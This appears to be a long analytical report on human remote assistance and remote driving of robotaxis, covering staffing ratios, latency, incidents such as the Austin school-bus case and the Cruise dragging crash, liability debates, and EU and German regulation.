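Several accounts describe more direct control in China, but most come from outsiders. *Comparing Robotaxis* draws on rides that Smith took in Wuhan and San Francisco in early 2025. He writes that when a robotaxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service needs help in Wuhan, a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates it with controls like those in a vehicle.

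Smith could not tell when someone was driving the car remotely. He suspected it on stretches where the car drove more assertively and its steering wheel moved more gradually. Once the car got stuck between two streams of merging traffic, and he thinks a remote driver got it out. If he is right, passengers in live traffic were depending on a mobile connection without knowing it. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news magazine, also reports that Apollo Go's safety operators in Wuhan issue remote commands, though these may not include steering.

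WeRide, another Chinese company, told investors that better software and an upgraded assistance system had allowed it to go from one remote staff member for every 10 vehicles in China in 2024 to one for every 40. The Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) adds that WeRide has one operator for every three cars in Saudi Arabia, and that its competitor Pony.ai has one for every 20.

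The article treats the ratio as a measure of how mature the technology is. That is partly fair, and the gap between China and Saudi Arabia fits the idea that a new location needs more help. But a company can also raise the ratio by letting cars wait longer or by no longer watching them continuously.

The ratio of cars to staff also depends on whether a company counts people on duty or people on the payroll. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Waymo's 70 seats would therefore need about 294 employees, before holidays and sick leave, and its 43 cars per agent on duty would become about ten per agent employed. WeRide did not specify in its statement which way it counts, so its 40 and Waymo's 43 may reflect quite different staffing levels.

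### Seven companies and no intervention rate

On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on the answers from the seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

Their reasons differed. May Mobility argued that companies' figures are not comparable because nobody has standardized them. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets and said a raw count would mislead because the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Missy Cummings, quoted in Futurism, offered a less flattering explanation: if people knew how often the assistants stepped in, they would see "how far away truly autonomous vehicles are".

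May Mobility is right that definitions matter, since one company might count every request and another only the requests that somebody answered. But a regulator could settle that with a short definition. The senator had already asked for a more precise figure, the share of sessions in which a human changed the car's driving plan, and none of the companies gave that either.

Motional came closest to publishing a trend. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional credits to better lane changing and avoidance. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell or rose. Starting from 1,000 interactions, for example, the total would have fallen to about 106 if the number about other matters stayed at 100, or risen to 15,000 if the number about such obstacles stayed at 900.

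A low rate of requests would not prove that a car is safe, because a car that rarely requests help may be capable or may fail to recognize when it needs help. If regulators judged companies by this number alone, engineers would have a reason to make the cars request help less often. More informative figures would include the share of agents' answers that were wrong and the share of those wrong answers that the ADS rejected. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and speed, so it must have some of these figures.

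### The argument about latency

The senator's office was also alarmed by how much the delays varied. The table combines the office's findings with the companies' letters. A dash means neither gives a figure.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 7 h 45 min |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | – | about 9 h |
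| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | – | about 9 h |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms to the vehicle | – | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | – |
| Tesla | – | – | 7.5 h of active work, plus breaks |
| Aurora | – | – | 12 h |

These figures are hard to compare. The Luxembourg researchers measured about 15 ms for the network between car and operator, so the companies' figures probably include some video processing, and may not all cover the same steps. Motional's 300 ms is the highest, but its round trip takes 380 ms, which is less than the 500 ms you get by doubling Waymo's overseas figure.

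Waymo and the senator's office disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo says its two American sites are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replies that the overseas figure is two-thirds higher. Both observations are correct. Distance has little effect on latency within one country, but the Philippines are about 11,000 kilometres from California. Light in optical fibre needs at least 55 ms to cover that, which is over half of the extra 100 ms in the overseas figure.

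The office says every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance. It cites the 300 ms figure from Neumeier's simulator experiment, which is a round-trip delay for continuous steering, whereas the companies report one-way delays. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, gives the usual reply that an uncertain car waits in a safe state and checks the advice before acting on it. Zoox similarly argues that if its staff are looking at an outdated picture, the car will not act on advice that conflicts with its actual surroundings.

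The reply is convincing for a stopped car, because transmission accounts for so little of the answer time. Moving Waymo's overseas staff to the US would save about 0.2 seconds per answer, and setting a limit on transmission delay for all companies would barely improve the quality of the answers.

The reply is weaker for a car that keeps driving while it waits for advice, because the scene may have changed by the time the advice arrives. The car's own check also cannot catch every bad answer. The office cites a Waymo car that passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. Averages also hide long delays. At May Mobility, the worst-case delay is about four times the typical delay.

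Several companies told the office that a car tries to enter a minimal risk condition if it cannot reach its operator in time. The office reads this as an admission that the cars depend on remote staff for safety. It looks more like ordinary good design, since a car that stops when its link fails is safer than one that continues without guidance. But the office is right to ask whether the car can always get out of the way by itself. Smith raises the same doubt about cars that pause in an active lane where a human driver would not.

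Tesla gave no latency figure, which is the most worrying gap in the table. Latency matters most when a person is steering, and Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff may do that.

Senator Markey asked companies how long it takes from a car's request until a human begins to deal with it, and from the human's input until the car acts. The first interval includes time in the queue, which can run to minutes in a crisis. Most companies answered a less useful question. Waymo replied only with the "matter of seconds" quoted earlier, and the office's report discusses only delays of milliseconds.

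### People who drive remotely for a living

In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues at Oxford studied people whose main job is remote driving. Sixteen drivers from five companies, working in Germany, the US, the UK and Sweden, filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed four drivers. All of them controlled vehicles directly, so their experience applies to the work that Baidu's staff reportedly do and much less to the work of Waymo's staff.

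Sixty-nine percent found remote driving more stressful than being a safety driver in the car, and nobody found it less stressful. One driver compared 100 kilometres of remote driving at 25 km/h in a dense city to driving 1,000 kilometres at 250 km/h. Both trips would take four hours, so the driver was describing the intensity of the work.

Delay remained the largest difficulty even for experienced drivers. Some felt used to it after one or two drives, while others needed a couple of months. One interviewee thought the brain needed up to six months to adjust fully, because the camera changes the apparent depth of the scene and the driver cannot feel acceleration. These reports rest on drivers' feelings of having adapted, which the Swedish simulator experiments showed to be unreliable.

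The drivers considered networks in major cities good enough for normal speeds below 35 mph, but they still worried about losing the connection. The vehicle can bring itself to a stop, but the driver may feel "completely disempowered" until the picture returns. One driver found a separate telephone link helpful for talking to passengers or the police. Poor connections also caused strain before they failed, because heavy video compression made the surroundings harder to see.

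Earlier work by Tener and Lanir (2022) found many of the same problems. According to Hardin and colleagues, that study held a remote-driving session with industry experts on a closed course and identified six groups of challenges: missing physical sensations, limits of human perception and thinking, video and communication quality, dealing with people remotely, impaired visibility and missing sounds. Of these, a faster network would help only with video and communication quality. The Oxford participants disagreed about sound, though three thought hearing the vehicle's surroundings made them safer.

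Each company trains remote drivers in its own way and doesn't share its methods. Those interviewed wanted common standards, practice handling pressure, and knowledge of local streets, including where the connection tends to drop. One estimate was that it takes six to eight weeks of training to feel comfortable. Motional trains remote assistants for a similar period, about 60 days, although their job is different.

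In the Oxford results, most drivers took a break of 10 to 15 minutes every hour and never drove for more than two hours at a time. Longer or more stressful sessions brought headaches, eye strain and stiff necks. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. They may spend much of that time waiting for a truck to need help, which is a different kind of strain, so the Oxford results cannot show how long such a shift should be.

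One driver said they could not imagine taking over a moving vehicle from a colleague, because it takes time to get one's bearings in a new place. This also applies to remote assistants, who have to get their bearings with every request.

Despite the stress, the drivers enjoyed the work about as much as driving from inside the car. They felt part of a community and had a say in the design of their systems. Regulators have worried that remote drivers might feel detached from the danger, as if playing a game, but the drivers interviewed rejected this and said they drove more defensively than usual. These accounts may be too favourable, since everyone interviewed still had the job and some were reluctant to criticise the technology.

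### What a good crash record can show

Waymo answers most doubts about its remote staff by citing its safety record. By June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver on board. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (357 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

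These percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 78 airbag crashes instead of 435. Wrong answers from remote agents can therefore have caused at most about 78 airbag crashes, or one per 3.5 million miles. The low total is evidence against the claim that remote staff make these cars more dangerous than human drivers.

But the record does not reveal how much good the agents do. The number of crashes is the result of three others:

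*crashes = crashes the cars would have had without agents − crashes agents prevented + crashes agents caused*

Only the total of 78 crashes is known. Remote agents could have made no difference, or they could have prevented 110 crashes and caused 10, in which case there would have been 178 without them. Waymo could halve its remote staff without anyone getting hurt in the first case, but doing so might be a serious mistake in the second.

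The total also depends on things unrelated to the remote assistants or the quality of the software, such as which roads the company serves and when it suspends service. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the real question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. The crash record is good evidence about that combination, but not about the assistants alone or what would happen if a company doubled the number of cars per assistant.

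Bad oversight may also do harm that doesn't appear in crash statistics, such as when a car blocks an ambulance or illegally passes a school bus without hitting anybody.

Waymo could measure the agents' contribution more directly by taking recorded requests and simulating what the car would have done without an answer. It wrote to the senator that it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so it already has the material for this test. For tasks that both its American and overseas staff handle, it could assign requests at random and compare how often each group is wrong, which would also show whether the extra 100 ms matters.

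## Incidents in which a remote person played a part

Until a company publishes tests like these, the best evidence of what can happen when a remote person's answer is wrong, late or missing comes from a few incidents on public roads.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. On the other side of the road a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (hinged signs on the driver's side) extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used video to work out what happened. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*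 (2026), the sequence was:

1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

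There was no crash. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include the reason for the agent's mistake, what was on the agent's screen or how long the agent took to answer. The agent may have looked between two flashes of the lights, been influenced by the four cars that had just driven past, or pressed the wrong button. The NTSB has published nothing that favours one of these explanations over the others.

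Distance and network delay are unlikely explanations. The agent was in the US, and the car was standing still, so an extra tenth of a second of delay would have made no difference.

The wording of the question may have been a problem, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "No" could refer to either. A mistaken "No" is also much more dangerous than a mistaken "Yes", since it sends the car past children who are boarding instead of making it wait a little longer. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, although two people looking at the same unclear picture could make the same mistake.

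CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the NTSB opened its investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. Its findings on the cause should therefore come in early 2027. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has since added another Austin school bus incident, from 25 March.

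Koopman describes an earlier incident, in January 2024, in which a Waymo car drove through a red light because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car entering the junction. Nobody reported an injury. Koopman relies on a *Forbes* article for the operator's part, and he does not say what the car had asked or what the operator could see.

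### Cars that did not ask, or did not wait

Most of the school bus incidents may have had nothing to do with remote staff, because a software fault could make a car set off without any human input. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because of this fault. The company had designed the software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could conclude that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and set the car moving again.

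Waymo had updated the software by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

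It is unclear how many of these incidents involved an answer from a human. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent almost six weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays at school buses and what criteria the software or a human uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also demanded all video of remote assistance in the incidents, which is the evidence needed to judge whether an agent had a fair chance of answering correctly.

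The most serious case of a car that did not wait for remote staff is the Cruise crash of October 2023. A robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, trapping the pedestrian underneath. The software misclassified the crash and began to pull the car over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet before the car shut down. According to Koopman, the car had sent a crash alert to Cruise's remote centre but started moving without waiting for a reply.

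A car travelling at 10 km/h covers twenty feet, about six metres, in just over two seconds. Nobody can open an alert, understand the scene and send a command in that time, so faster staff would not have helped. The car would have had to stay still until somebody had checked.

On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. An empty Waymo car braked but hit her, then stopped in its lane. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

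Remote staff had no known part in the collision, but their actions afterwards matter because Cruise's software badly misjudged whether to move a car after it had hit somebody. The NTSB has not yet described how the agent made sure that the way was clear. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that NHTSA is also examining Waymo's response after the impact.

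### The freeway closures of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in the city. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

There is no public evidence that remote staff were consulted in either incident. The DMV and Waymo statements in Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, and in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* do not mention them. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted article, reports that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers and that the highway patrol had no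 communication with Waymo about the incident. This makes it less likely that a remote person was working with the police, but it does not rule out an exchange between the car and an agent.

More is known about similar incidents earlier in the year. On 18 May seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In the recall that followed, Waymo wrote that the software could fail to recognize a construction zone, or could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If the software does not recognize a construction zone, nothing prompts the car to send a question about it. CBS News reported another case in May, in which a passenger, Elliot Slade, saw construction signs, lights and police ahead while the car sped up. The software apparently had not detected the problem.

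Even a request might not have helped much, because a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in the half minute an answer can take.

### Answers that came too late

The best-documented case of slow answers from remote staff occurred during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services.

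Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions on already congested streets. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park the cars or call them back.

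Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car and at least 53 hours in total. Slow answers did not cause all of this delay. Waymo says the total may include cars caught in ordinary traffic, and that only a review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo had to retrieve the car by hand in the rest, at most 63 cases, and it knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car.

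The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted before Waymo took corrective action. Waymo's reply does not give their length, the number of requests, or how long agents took to answer them, so it is unclear whether a typical wait was 3 minutes or 30 minutes.

The agents may have answered every question correctly. The trouble arose because the cars needed confirmation from a limited number of people, and the queue grew much as in the earlier staffing example. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them.

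The second remedy, having cars request fewer confirmations, is a little awkward for Waymo because it makes the cars more dangerous during a blackout unless they can cross dark junctions safely without asking. If they can, the confirmations were causing a lot of congestion while adding little safety. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often an agent told a car not to go.

A mass shooting in Austin in early 2026 led to another delay. A Waymo car near the scene stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance, while trying to make a U-turn to pick up a passenger. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video in which a police officer arrived after about 30 seconds and scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. The officer needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and almost a minute more to switch off the ADS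 and drive away.

Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes, which is quick for a stranded car but would be a long delay for an ambulance. The ambulance took another route, and the police reported no serious consequences. Axios does not establish whether the car had sent a request for help before the officer arrived, so the remote staff may have responded late, or the car may not have sent a request. In either case, the remote staff helped someone at the scene move the car instead of moving it themselves.

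### Crashes while somebody was driving remotely

Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at low speed, and by October 2026 it had reported five crashes while they were driving. The crashes appear in reports that companies running automated vehicles must file with NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* repeats Electrek's later count.

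| Date and city | Situation | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car was stuck in a dead-end street | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
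| August 2026, Dallas | The car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was in an alley between a pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

All five incidents seem to involve trouble seeing or judging what was close to the car. A front camera gives a poor view of the space beside the bumpers, and long grass can hide a stump from any camera. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher quoted in WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, wonders what the operators in the two earliest crashes could see, how sharp the picture was and how long it took to reach them. The last question is hard to answer because Tesla did not give Senator Markey a latency figure.

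Tesla caps remote driving at 10 mph, and two of the crashes happened just below that speed. The cap probably limited the damage, but neither it nor the safety monitors in the cars prevented the crashes.

### Sorting the failures

A remote oversight system can fail because the car sends no request, the human answers wrongly or late, or the car acts on an unsafe answer. These failures can combine in a single incident, as in Austin, where the agent gave a wrong answer and the car accepted it. A better design could have stopped the error at either point. Remote driving needs to be treated separately because the person controls the car instead of answering its requests.

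| Incident | Fault | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | The car sent an alert but did not wait | Staying still until a person had checked |
| Waymo red light, January 2024 | Wrong answer, accepted | A correct answer, or a second check |
| School buses before the 2025 recall | No request, by Waymo's account | Software that keeps waiting |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Late answers | Fewer requests, more staff or an earlier suspension |
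| Austin school bus, January 2026 | Wrong answer, accepted | A correct answer, or a second check |
| Austin shooting, early 2026 | Late answer or no request | A quicker way to move the car |
| Freeway construction zones, May 2026 | Probably no request | Better detection of closed lanes |
| Freeway incidents, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Five Tesla crashes, 2025–2026 | Errors by remote drivers | A better close-up view, or lower speed |

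A better-informed agent would have helped in only some of these incidents. The Cruise crash and the construction-zone incidents are the most worrying for anyone who relies on remote assistance, because the person meant to provide a check had no chance to do so.

### Responsibility for a bad answer

The companies say that their assistants only give advice. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, goes further, writing that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions". Koopman quotes this claim and rejects it.

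The Austin case appears to conflict with that sentence. The car was stopped until the agent answered, then drove off. If the agent had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman cites questions about school buses and red lights as proof that remote assistants play a part in safety.

The companies reasonably reply that the car keeps looking for people and will brake for them whatever the agent has said. Waymo made this point about the buses in its recall, saying that the sensors and software for detecting people and avoiding collisions were fully working as the cars drove past. This makes a wrong answer from an agent less dangerous than careless steering.

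But braking for a child is less safe than waiting at the bus. In Santa Monica, by Waymo's account, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to come out from behind the stopped vehicle. It braked hard from about 17 mph but was still travelling at just under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo calculates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, as Blad reports. That may well be true, but a car waiting for a school bus would not hit a child at all. The law makes traffic stop because children may run out too late for anyone to brake, so the onboard check cannot make up for a wrong answer about the bus.

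In both known cases where a remote person gave the car a wrong answer, the answer concerned a traffic signal and the car followed it, even though it was able to reject bad advice.

Koopman also argues that the arrangement leaves nobody accountable. The assistant is not responsible because the computer is driving, and the computer cannot usefully be held responsible because it is not a legal person and has no duty of care. Koopman imagines a tired, badly paid assistant in another country who tells a car in Oklahoma that a pedestrian is a shadow. If the pedestrian dies, Koopman writes, there would be "literally nobody responsible", because Oklahoma law holds the ADS responsible for traffic violations.

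This overstates the known cases. The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, under the jurisdiction of American courts. Waymo received 12 citations over school buses in less than two months, so the traffic law was being enforced, even if a citation is a small matter for a company of that size. An injured person could also sue the company.

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, and a jury can easily judge a person who looked at a school bus with flashing lights and answered "No". A product liability case requires proof that the product was defective, which could mean hiring experts to argue about software. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, interviews a lawyer named Gallun, who thinks the companies much prefer product liability. Koopman objects to making victims fight a product liability case when human error probably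 decided the outcome.

The stronger version of Koopman's argument is that the companies' account makes it slow and expensive for the victim to hold anyone accountable. He would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the ADS is engaged, including when it accepts bad advice. He strongly advises against blaming the assistants, who could become what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", people whose main function is to take the blame when a machine fails.

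The Austin case supports this remedy. Waymo chose the question, the display and the training, and it built software that would drive past a bus after a single "No" from an agent. The NTSB may yet find that the agent was careless, but people who answer questions all day will occasionally click the wrong answer, and a company that employs them has to expect that.

Responsibility is easier to assign when a person drives the car remotely. Koopman gives a remote driver the same safety responsibilities as any other driver, and in its federal reports Tesla now marks crashes that happen during remote driving as having a remote operator. Tesla also shares the responsibility, because its choice of speed limit, cameras and network affects how well a remote driver can do the job.

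### Why these cases give no failure rate

Nobody outside the companies knows how many answers remote staff give, so this list, with two wrong answers in two years, cannot show whether they are dangerous or rarely make mistakes.

If Waymo's 70 agents on duty spend 5% of their time giving 30-second answers, they give about 70,000 answers a week. At 50%, they give about 700,000. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong, which would be an excellent record for a person doing repetitive work, there would still be between 7 and 70 wrong answers every week. Either Waymo's agents make fewer errors than that, or most of their wrong answers never become public.

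The second possibility is quite likely. Many wrong answers only make a car wait unnecessarily, and the ADS rejects some of the others. The Austin answer became known because the school bus had cameras that film passing traffic and the school district was already reporting Waymo's cars. If an agent sends a car through a red light at an empty junction, the only record may be in the company's own logs.

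A comparison with human drivers is also missing. Six vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, five of them driven by people. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the school district used to record more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, and that Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country. Those figures cover different areas and different numbers of vehicles, so they can't be used to compare how often each kind of driver passes a bus. But the number of violations by human drivers makes it hard to argue that a driver on the scene would reliably have stopped.

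The Tesla reports have the same gap. Electrek notes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but the reports only cover collisions. Tesla does not publish how many times its staff have driven cars remotely. Five crashes would be one in 100 if they had done so 500 times by then, or one in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times. Some of the crashes were also very minor, such as touching a parked SUV at 0.4 mph, which an ordinary motorist would be unlikely to report to a federal agency.

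## Tests, audits and legal requirements

An authority approving a driverless fleet can read the company's documents, inspect the equipment, test the vehicle or the remote staff, and ask for reports once the cars are on the road. It has no ready figure for how often the remote staff make mistakes. The EU and Germany have detailed rules, but these cover the vehicle and its equipment much more closely than the remote staff's judgement.

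### EU approval of the vehicle

A driverless vehicle model in the EU needs type approval, an official confirmation that it meets technical rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the rules for the model's automated driving system (ADS). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves.

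The regulation calls the remote person a "remote intervention operator" and forbids this person to drive. The operator may do the following:

- switch the ADS on or off, or restart it;
- tell the vehicle to stop in a minimal risk condition;
- confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed, while the vehicle is standing still;
- after a minimal risk stop, ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h;
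- change the route or the stopping points, and help passengers.

This covers the simple case where a stopped car proposes a plan and a person approves it. It less clearly covers cases where the person proposes a different path or answers a question about a school bus, and the list does not mention perception modification. A separate provision lets somebody drive the vehicle by remote control at up to 6 km/h, but only from within ten metres and with the vehicle in direct sight. Tesla's practice of driving a stranded car from a distant desk would not fit these rules.

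To get approval, the manufacturer describes to the authority when the vehicle requests help, how it does so and what happens if the request fails. The manufacturer's hazard analysis has to cover a lost connection and mistakes or misunderstandings by the remote operator. The authority, or a testing organization working for it, spot-checks this material, audits the manufacturer's safety management and carries out or witnesses tests.

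The tests of the vehicle are precise. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. The regulation sets no comparable standard for how well the operator must see or decide, but the authority must test what happens when the operator overrides the ADS and check problems such as a poor connection or an absent operator.

An override test checks that the vehicle follows instructions, but the companies' main safety claim is that their vehicles do not follow bad advice. Testing that claim would require deliberately giving the vehicle wrong instructions. An authority could add such a test, because the regulation allows scenarios beyond the listed ones, but is not required to.

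The vehicle must also have "vision systems", such as cameras, so that the operator can assess the situation inside and outside the vehicle. A company that sent its operators only an object list would probably fail this requirement. But the performance requirements set no limit on how old the picture may be.

After a collision, the rule requires the vehicle to aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. The vehicle may not resume normal operation until the remote operator, its own self-checks, or both have confirmed that it is safe. The rule might not have prevented the dragging in the 2023 Cruise crash, because pulling over counts as reaching a minimal risk condition and no human has to approve it.

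The vehicle must record each request to the remote operator and each input the operator sends back, with the position, the software version and a time accurate to one second. That is precise enough to calculate answer times but much too coarse to measure network delay. The required data do not include the picture on the operator's screen, so an investigator could establish that the operator answered "No" after 12 seconds, but not whether the right answer was visible.

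Manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and send the authority a yearly report on other events. The yearly report covers communication problems and contact with the remote operator related to major failures. It does not specifically cover wrong answers given while everything was working, as happened at the school bus in Austin.

The European Commission (2026) has since amended the regulation, adding technical specifications for automated valet parking and changing the annex on how authorities assess compliance. The regulation leaves the safe operation of approved vehicles in traffic to the member states, so the remote person's licence and working conditions are largely a national matter.

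### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has separate rules for supervising a self-driving vehicle and for driving a vehicle remotely. Its law on autonomous driving requires every self-driving vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch it off and approve manoeuvres. A 2022 ordinance, reproduced on the legal website Verkehrslexikon, sets out the supervisor's duties and qualifications and the permits needed for the vehicle and its operating area.

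There is little experience of how well remote supervision works in regular service. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls the 2022 ordinance a milestone but says that the step from trials to regular operation has stalled. Bitkom wants rules that are more practical and cheaper to follow, as one would expect from an industry association. Still, if few vehicles have left the trial stage, German authorities have had little chance to see whether a technical supervisor catches mistakes.

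### Germany's rules for remote driving

The most detailed requirements for a remote person are in the German transport ministry's remote-driving ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025. The vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet company, needs a permit for each vehicle from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and approval of the operating area from the responsible state authority. Companies could use an older system of individual exemptions until the end of 2026.

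The ordinance sets a numerical limit on latency. The delay from camera to screen plus the delay from the driver's controls to the vehicle's actuators (the motors that move the steering and brakes) should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the driver has to slow down so that the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have travelled in 0.2 seconds at the original speed:

*adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds*

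At 50 km/h, the vehicle may travel 2.8 metres during the delay. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h, and at half a second to 20 km/h. With a four-second delay, like the one in Minneapolis, the limit would be 2.5 km/h. If the delay is still too long at the lower speed, the calculation starts again from that speed, so a constant delay of 0.25 seconds would bring the limit down from 50 km/h to 40, then 32, then 26, until the vehicle was crawling.

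This form of limit is sensible because the danger depends on speed as well as delay. However, the ordinance excludes the time the actuators take to move after the command reaches them. The research car in Luxembourg had a total delay of about 500 ms over 5G, but roughly 270 ms of that came from its steering controller and motors. By the German definition its delay would be about 230 ms, and it could drive at 44 km/h where the normal limit is 50 km/h. At 44 km/h it would travel about six metres during its actual delay, more than twice the 2.8 metres the rule is meant to allow.

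For cars and vans, the driver must see at least 210 degrees across and 40 degrees up and down, as well as the views mirrors would give. The driver must also hear the surroundings and cannot switch the sound off. The display must let the driver clearly classify moving and stationary objects at an adequate distance, even in the dark or bad weather.

That last requirement comes closest to the first condition for meaningful oversight, that the person can see what matters. But it works properly only for camera video. In a scene drawn from an object list, every object looks clearly classified, even one the software has mislabelled. The ordinance appears to have been written for cameras, since it measures latency from the moment an image is recorded. To judge a drawn scene, an authority would need to compare it with the real street.

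**The driver.** A remote driver must:

- be at least 21 and have held the right licence for three years without a break;
- work for the vehicle's keeper and sit in Germany;
- meet the health standards for drivers who carry passengers;
- complete training that covers latency, video faults, motion sickness, workload and communication with the police;
- pass an alcohol test before each shift;
- drive one vehicle at a time.

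The location rule probably helps law enforcement more than it helps limit latency, which already has its own limit. The ordinance treats the remote driver as the vehicle's legal driver, and German police and courts can reach a driver who is in Germany.

The control station must continuously check that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves the seat or does not react to an inattention warning, the vehicle must stop on its own. This guards against a driver falling asleep, but it cannot detect that an alert driver has overlooked a pedestrian.

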